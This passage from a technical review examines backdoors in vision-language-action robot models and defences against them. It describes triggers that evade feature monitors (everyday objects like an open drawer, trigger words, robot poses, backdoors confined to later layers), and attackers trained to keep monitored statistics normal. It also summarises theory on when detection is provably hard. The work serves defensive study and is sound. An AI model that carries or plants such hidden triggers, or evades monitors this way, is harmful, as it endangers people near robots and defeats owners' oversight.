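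By Fu and colleagues' measure, residual attack success on the strawberry task was only 11.8%, although the robot failed half the time. The two figures differ because the backdoored model completed only 17 of 30 strawberry trials even without the trigger, compared with 26 of 30 for an untampered model. Planting the backdoor had made the model worse at the task, and repairing the image cannot undo that. With only 30 trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 33% to 67% for the strawberries and 63% to 90% for the blocks.

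### Where image repair goes wrong

Fu and colleagues' appendix distinguishes three reasons why a triggered robot may still fail. The alarm score may stay below the threshold, so no repair begins. TrustVLA may repair the wrong part of the image. Or it may find a plausible region and lower the score, but fill the region in so badly that the robot can't complete its task.

The TrustVLA results allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of failure lowers the success rate. On LIBERO-Goal, the trigger still reduced success by 9.2 percentage points with TrustVLA running. The drop was only 0.8 points when TrustVLA was given the trigger's true position, so poor filling was a minor problem. The 11 missed detections on this suite can explain at most 2.2 points. At least 6 points therefore seem to come from choosing a region in the wrong place or of the wrong size. On LIBERO-10, TrustVLA missed no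 detections, and the choice of region accounts for about 7.6 of the 8.8 points lost. Each success rate is uncertain by about three points, but on both suites locating the trigger appears harder than filling it in.

Cluttered scenes caused the most problems. In a smaller check with 50 triggered LIBERO-10 episodes, all five failures came from two of the ten tasks, placing a mug and a pudding with a plate and putting a book into a compartment of a desk caddy. In both tasks, the robot needs to see several objects close together, and repairing too large an area may hide one of them.

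Choosing a rule that works on every suite is also hard. The final version of TrustVLA merges neighbouring regions if hiding them lowers the alarm score by similar amounts. In the 200-episode test, merging raised triggered success on LIBERO-10 from 57.0% to 83.5% but lowered it on LIBERO-Goal from 86.5% to 74.0%. Fu and colleagues state that they fixed all settings before the final triggered tests. Still, comparing such rules requires triggered rollouts, which a user with an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

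The search for the region also takes time. On LIBERO-Spatial with BadVLA, TrustVLA added an average of 17.6 milliseconds per query to clean rollouts and 49.2 to triggered ones, but it searched for a region on only 7.5% of the triggered queries. If ordinary monitoring takes equally long in clean and triggered rollouts, each search took about 0.42 seconds. That is about as long as the robot takes to carry out a chunk of eight actions at 20 steps a second, so it has to pause for the search or carry out a triggered chunk in the meantime.

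Searches were rarer on LIBERO-10, at 2.7% of triggered queries, and rollouts there are longer. Both figures would be consistent with TrustVLA searching once per rollout and then reusing the region it found. Reusing the region would work better for a block of pixels that stays in one corner of the image than for an object that the arm might push or that a wrist camera sees from changing angles.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the robot's action on a repaired image can differ from its action on the clean image. If the repaired image's features lie within a distance $\eta$ of the clean image's features, and the action changes by at most $L$ times any change in the features, then the two actions differ by at most $L\eta$. The proof assumes that TrustVLA has detected the trigger and found the right region. They acknowledge that this limit doesn't guarantee the same action from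 a model that picks actions from discrete bins, where a tiny change near a boundary can switch the choice.

### Retraining the model

Image repair leaves the backdoor in place, so the defence has to work every time the trigger appears. *TMT* also tests a way to remove the backdoor. The method starts with two copies of a simulated scene, one clean and one with the trigger. A frozen copy of the backdoored model receives the clean image and chooses an action chunk, and the simulator carries out those actions in both scenes. This produces pairs of images that show the robot at the same point in the task, with and without the trigger.

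A second copy of the model then learns to give the frozen copy's clean action for both images. If $\pi$ is the frozen model, $\pi_\psi$ the one in training, $o$ and $\tilde o$ the clean and triggered images, and $u$ the instruction, training minimises the average of

$$\big\|\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\big\|^2+\big\|\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\big\|^2$$

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the model to ignore the trigger. For DropVLA, the triggered version also adds the word "carefully" to the instruction. The method does not need an untampered model, because a backdoored one already behaves normally in clean scenes.

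| Attack | Clean success before | Clean success after | Triggered success before | Triggered success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

These are the best recovery figures for any of the defences on LIBERO-10, though *TMT* calls them preliminary. Unlike the detectors, this recovery method requires the owner to already know the trigger and be able to reproduce it, in order to build the triggered scene. An alarm from TMT identifies a suspicious rollout but not the object or word responsible. TrustVLA's search could supply a candidate region for visual triggers, but no one has tested the two methods together.

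The paired scenes are also much easier to create in a simulator than with a physical robot, where someone would have to arrange the objects identically twice and replay the same movements. Even then, the scenes would diverge if the arm touched the trigger object in one of them. *TMT* reports the retraining results only for simulation.

*TMT* also does not report whether the retrained model resists a trigger of a different size or colour, or a second backdoor with its own trigger. There is no particular reason to expect training on one trigger to remove the second backdoor. Retraining also changes the model's features, so the owner would need to collect new clean rollouts and refit the monitor.

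Repairs that don't require the trigger have done worse on robot models. Fu and colleagues tried resetting the 20% of the model's modules that had changed most from a clean base model. Average attack success remained at 99.9% for BadVLA and 60.1% for INFUSE. They also tried fine-pruning, which removes suspicious units from the network. The INFUSE model then failed all 500 clean episodes on LIBERO-Spatial.

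*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a more selective repair that uses a signal from clean data to choose which channels to restore in each layer. The method is designed for models that answer in text. An imperfect repair may do more harm in a robot, because small errors in its actions add up over a rollout.

### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. If the robot stops and abandons its task, every false alarm on an otherwise successful rollout causes a failure. With TMT's false-alarm rate of 8.57% on unseen GoBA tasks, clean success would fall from 95% to about 87%, assuming that false alarms are equally likely on successful and failed rollouts. At the 0.57% rate for BadVLA, the drop would be about half a percentage point.

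If a person has to inspect the robot after each alarm, their workload matters more than the lost tasks. A LIBERO-10 rollout lasts at most 520 steps, or 26 seconds at 20 steps a second. A robot running rollouts of that length back to back would complete about 138 an hour. It would raise a false alarm about every 76 minutes at the lower false-alarm rate and every 5 minutes at the higher one. Someone interrupted every 5 minutes, almost always by a false alarm, will probably start dismissing the alarms.

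Repairing the image seems less disruptive, because the robot keeps working. Bera's results partly support this. Across both models and all four tasks, the robots succeeded in 204 of 240 clean trials without a defence and 199 of 240 with Bera. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the clean pictures Bera altered, so it is unknown how much each unnecessary repair affects performance.

TrustVLA's simulated results don't provide that figure either, because TrustVLA raised no false alarms and so never repaired a clean image. On the physical arm, Fu and colleagues report no clean trials with TrustVLA running. In *TMT*'s comparison, TrustVLA flagged about half of the clean rollouts on unseen GoBA tasks. Each of those alarms would have led to a search, followed by an altered image or a halt.

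Repairing the image unnecessarily can be more dangerous than stopping the robot unnecessarily. Suppose an unfamiliar but harmless object, such as somebody's hand, causes the alarm. Hiding the hand lowers the score, so TrustVLA treats it as a trigger and paints it out of the image. The robot then moves as if the space were empty. The same can happen after a correct alarm if the trigger is a physical object. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the purple block was still on the table after TrustVLA had removed it from the image. A collision sensor that doesn't use the repaired image would reduce this risk.

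Retraining wastes the most resources when an alarm is false, but it is also the easiest response to avoid. The owner has to reproduce the trigger before retraining, and can check whether the robot's behaviour changes when the suspected object or word is present and returns to normal when it is removed. If the behaviour doesn't change over repeated trials, there is no known trigger to train against. The alarm may have been false, or the owner may have tested the wrong object or word.

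## Backdoors that leave perception features looking normal

A feature monitor can detect a backdoor only if the trigger makes the monitored features unusual. BadVLA trains the model to produce this change. Other backdoors can work while leaving features normal in at least the perception module, which processes only the image.

Even if a backdoor works, it may not be detectable from perception features, because they are only part of what determines the robot's action. The complete input (image, instruction and robot state) is enough to detect it in principle. If the backdoor is effective and well hidden, the model acts wrongly on most triggered inputs and few clean ones, so a detector that flagged exactly the inputs that cause wrong actions would catch most triggered inputs and raise few false alarms. But a defender doesn't know which inputs those are.

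The table gives four cases in which perception features may look normal:

| Trigger | What the perception features register | Where else a monitor could look |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday arrangement, such as an open drawer | An ordinary object in an ordinary state | Deeper layers, actions |
| A word in the instruction | No change until the arm moves differently | Instruction text, deeper layers, actions |
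| A pose of the robot | The arm, as far as the camera sees it | Robot state, deeper layers, actions |
| A visible object, with the backdoor only in later layers | The object, exactly as in an untampered model | The image, for unfamiliar objects; deeper layers; actions |

### An everyday arrangement

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in π0, a VLA that generates continuous actions instead of choosing each value from a set of bins. The triggers included an inverted cup in simulation and an open drawer in tests with a physical Franka arm. FlowHijack trains the model on wrong actions, and its objective doesn't reward distance between triggered and clean features.

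For comparison, FlowHijack adapted BadVLA to π0, using the same triggers and a training objective meant to separate triggered features from clean ones. The table shows the share of rollouts that failed with and without the inverted cup. The FlowHijack figures are for a version that shifts the robot's movements slightly off target.

| Suite | Adapted BadVLA, no trigger | Adapted BadVLA, trigger | FlowHijack, no trigger | FlowHijack, trigger |
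|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 25.3% | 62.2% | 17.2% | 64.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 5.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Object | 3.3% | 68.9% | 1.2% | 73.1% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 4.9% | 13.4% | 4.0% | 91.1% |

An and colleagues suggest that forced separation fails because the model has learned to treat upright and inverted cups as much the same. This explanation fits the results on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial, but on the other two suites the adapted BadVLA did almost as well as FlowHijack. The researchers also kept BadVLA's original training settings, which may not suit π0. Still, the everyday trigger does seem to be the difficulty, because the adapted BadVLA caused failure in at least 95% of rollouts on every suite when the trigger was a white block of pixels.

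FlowHijack can therefore plant a working backdoor where an attempt to force the features apart largely fails. The study doesn't measure how far FlowHijack moves the perception features. Clean and triggered points overlap in one of its plots, but they represent the quantities from which π0 generates its movements, not the perception features. FlowHijack's training also changed the layers that process the image, so it isn't an example of a backdoor confined to later layers.

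The backdoored model must still represent the cup's inversion, since the attack success rate on LIBERO-Goal was near 10% when the cup was upright or on its side. But a model without the backdoor may represent the inversion too, and a monitor whose clean reference set contains inverted cups will treat them as normal.

An ordinary trigger is also risky for the attacker because it can appear by accident. If a drawer is open in one of every 20 clean recordings, the robot will probably fail in those recordings, and an operator who reviews the failures may notice the open drawer.

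The robot's actions are harder to use for detecting a backdoor. An and colleagues tested a filter on LIBERO-Goal that rejects movements ending more than 10 cm from where the task requires. It reduced attack success from 100% to 17.8% for a version of FlowHijack that sends the arm to a fixed pose, but attack success was still 82.2% for the version that shifts movements slightly. The second version's speed profile also resembled a normal one, so a speed limit wouldn't catch it.

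### A word or a pose

The perception module never receives the instruction, so a monitor that uses only that module's features can't detect a trigger word until the arm starts moving differently.

In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues tested a version of DropVLA that appears to use only a text trigger. Its attack success rate averaged between 94.5% and 95.3% on each of three VLAs. On SpatialVLA, it did better than what appears to be the image-only version, which averaged 73.8%. An and colleagues, however, consider words poor triggers because VLAs rely mainly on vision. In their tests, an untampered π0 still opened a drawer when they added "with cup" to the instruction, and still put a bowl on a plate when the instruction was only "put the on the plate". But how an untampered model responds to a word is weak evidence about a model trained to react to it.

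The instruction is the easiest place to look for such a trigger. An operator whose robot does a few set jobs could accept only instructions from a fixed list, which would block any trigger word that those instructions don't contain. This is less practical for a robot that takes free-form requests, where a trigger word like "carefully" wouldn't look suspicious. A monitor on the word tokens has a similar problem, because new tasks also bring new words.

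A pose trigger might be a particular gripper height or wrist angle. The original OpenVLA receives no separate reading of the robot's state, so a pose could affect it only through the camera image. Other VLAs encode the state directly with a small network, so a wrist rotation of a few degrees could activate a backdoor in them while barely changing the perception features.

The trigger pose has to be rare in clean rollouts, or ordinary tests would reveal the backdoor. If 10% of clean rollouts passed through it and then failed, a model that otherwise succeeded 97% of the time would succeed only about 87% of the time. This rarity helps the defender, because a robot's state is a few numbers, and clean rollouts can cover the usual range of those numbers much better than they can cover all possible images. The monitor would have to check the numbers together, since the trigger could be an unusual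 combination of ordinary joint angles.

New tasks would still be a problem, as they were in *TMT*'s simulated tests for RND, which used only the robot's state.

### A backdoor stored only in later layers

If an attacker changes only the backbone or the action head, the perception module computes the same features for an image as it would in an untampered model. When the trigger is a red mug, those features encode the mug but not its role as a trigger, because only the later layers connect the mug with the wrong action.

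A monitor on these features can still flag the mug if mugs are rare in the clean reference set. But it would flag the mug just as readily on an untampered robot, and could also flag a harmless object that looked as unusual. Changing the score can't fix this, because the features contain no information about how the later layers will respond to the mug. The mug may also shift the features only slightly, as BadVLA's trigger did before training.

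In the backbone, the features of a scene with the trigger and a scene with a harmless mug should start to differ in unusual ways as the model begins to compute the wrong action. But if the backdoor is entirely in the action head, the backbone's features for a given input also match an untampered model's. Only the action head's features and the resulting actions can then reveal the backdoor.

Users often retrain the action head on their own data, which can disable a backdoor placed there. INFUSE mostly stopped working after such retraining when it was confined to the parts that change most. The backbone changes much less, so an attacker who wants a backdoor to last has a reason to put it there, which gives defenders a reason to monitor the backbone.

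### Why a trigger can pass for an ordinary feature

Researchers have also built backdoors for image classifiers in which triggered features are much less separable from clean ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of the data.

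They argue that nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed, so there is no independent standard for what doesn't belong in a training set. They also argue that a trigger can be something that does belong. For example, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered collection tended to label other pictures as cats when they contained a hat.

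Such triggers can arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball". A defence that flags hats because they influence the classifier would also have to flag tennis balls, since the data don't show which of the two an attacker planted. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on assumptions and can fail when they don't hold. Separability of features is one of these assumptions.

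They support this conclusion with examples, not a theorem. Their formal result shows what a defender can prove after making an assumption, in this case that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when it has trained on $k$ other examples with that feature. The output here is the classification margin, which measures how strongly the model favours an example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such example:

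$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose the trigger appears in $p$ of the $n$ training examples, and that its strength at a given $k$ exceeds that of every other feature with $p$ examples by at least $\delta$. Suppose also that a linear formula can predict the model's outputs from the list of examples it trained on, with a mean squared error of at most $\kappa$. The theorem then states that if

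$$\delta>2pC\sqrt{\kappa}\;n^{1/4}$$

for a certain constant $C$, one optimisation problem has the poisoned examples as its only solution. The problem is to find the $p$ examples that raise one another's outputs the most, compared with the effect of the rest of the training set.

Solving this problem exactly is too slow, so Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximation, which they tested against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In every case, removing the suspect examples and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. In one attack with 1.5% of the data poisoned, accuracy on triggered images was 19.9% without a defence and 85.1% with the new method. Two defences that rely on separated features, activation clustering and spectral signatures, gave 19.7% and 31.0%.

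The assumption about strength can fail even when the backdoor works. One of the eight attacks used so many poisoned examples that adding another made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller random subsets solved the problem.

The theorem is of little direct use to a robot's owner. It identifies poisoned training examples, but the owner of a downloaded model doesn't have the training data, and each test required training 100,000 small classifiers. The assumption is also hard to apply to robots, because many features of a scene should strongly affect what a robot does. For example, a robot told to put a cup in a drawer has to act differently if the drawer is already open.

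But an operator often knows which features shouldn't matter. For example, an open drawer across the room should not affect how the arm lifts a cup from the table. If it does, an alarm is useful even if nobody planted the behaviour.

### When detection is provably possible or hard

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees one input at a time, as a robot monitor does. They chose this setting partly because earlier cryptographic work had shown that a backdoor can be undetectable to a defender who has only the model and no suspicious input. They define detection through a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

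1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to decide which.

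The defender can read the whole function and draw further clean inputs. If there is no limit on computing time, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of outputs, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Detection is therefore nearly certain when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1/VC. The defender can repeatedly learn a function from small samples of the suspect function's outputs, then use a majority vote of the learned functions to estimate the correct output for the suspect input. This works because a small sample is unlikely to include any of the few inputs that the attacker changed.

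Under the formula, the defender's guarantee is stronger when the backdoor affects fewer clean inputs. If an inverted cup appears in 1% of ordinary scenes, the guarantee disappears once the VC dimension reaches the order of 100. As a rough illustration, if a large model's VC dimension were seven billion, the number of parameters in OpenVLA, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one clean input in seven billion for the guarantee to hold. A robot making six queries a second would take about 37 years to receive seven billion inputs.

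Christiano and colleagues also prove results for defenders with limited computing time. If an algorithm can efficiently learn every function in a class from examples, the class also has an efficient detector. The reverse isn't always true, so detection can be easier than learning.

In a decision tree of moderate size, for example, a backdoor has to leave an internal trace. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf $d$ tests deep receives one input in $2^d$. The detector flags inputs that reach an unusually deep leaf.

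Suppose that trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the answer for one input in $2^{40}$. If the trigger reaches depth $d$ in the original tree and $d^*$ in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on at least one input in $2^{d+d^*}$, so the two depths must add up to at least 40. A random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. The trigger therefore almost always reaches a depth below 20 in the original tree and above 20 in the backdoored one. An alarm at depth 20 would miss at most about 0.1% of triggers and flag at most about 0.1% of clean inputs.

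For richer classes of functions, a defender may be unable to compute any such signal in reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can represent essentially any fast computation on inputs of a fixed length. They assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that software can scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient detector can find noticeably better than by guessing, even if it reads internal features.

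Several differences limit what these theorems imply for robots:

- The attacker in the game can't choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues require this because an attacker with a free choice could too easily make the backdoor undetectable. Attackers in the robot studies choose their own triggers.
- The theorems cover single answers of 0 or 1. A VLA produces sequences of movements, each of which changes the next image.
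- Clean inputs come from one distribution that the defender can sample. A robot that starts a new task breaks this assumption.
- The hardness result is a worst case that depends on deliberately scrambled circuits. It doesn't show that ordinary training on poisoned demonstrations produces undetectable backdoors.

### Combining signals and testing against informed attackers

One response to these problems is to monitor several signals at once. Checking the instruction could catch an odd word, monitoring the robot's state could catch a rare pose, and monitoring deeper layers and actions could catch backdoors that the perception features don't reveal. An and colleagues also call for defences that inspect how a model generates its actions. But each additional monitor can raise false alarms.

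A defender could also check whether the robot's planned actions depend on things that shouldn't affect its task. Before the arm moves, software could query the model again with an irrelevant object hidden or an unnecessary word removed, and compare the planned actions. A large change would be suspicious wherever in the model the backdoor was stored. It is hard to choose what to hide. It is also hard to decide how large a change to allow, because untampered models react somewhat to irrelevant objects too.

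Fu and colleagues exclude non-visual triggers, severe scene changes, attackers who adapt to the defence, and semantic triggers, such as those inseparable from the task's objects, from their claims for TrustVLA. For triggers that don't occupy a small region of the image, such as a filter over the whole picture, they intend TrustVLA to raise an alarm and halt the robot instead of repairing the image, but they don't test this. The robot halts only if there is an alarm, so halting offers no protection against a trigger that leaves TrustVLA's score in the normal range.

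Fu and colleagues ran a small test of TrustVLA against an informed attacker, using two BadVLA models trained to keep the statistics that TrustVLA monitors close to their clean values. Without a defence, both models failed in every triggered episode. TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered episodes for each model and raised no false alarms in 50 clean ones. With samples of 50, the true detection rate could be as low as about 93%. Fu and colleagues also don't report how much the extra training changed the monitored statistics, so the attacker may not have come close to evading the monitor.

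According to Fu and colleagues, an attacker would have to meet four competing conditions to defeat TrustVLA. The alarm score must stay normal, hiding any small region must not lower it much, the robot must still succeed on clean tasks, and the trigger must still work. But TrustVLA hides regions only after an alarm, so an attacker who keeps the score normal doesn't need to meet the second condition. The test also used a backdoor that works by separating features, so it is a poor guide to attacks that don't depend on separation, such as FlowHijack.
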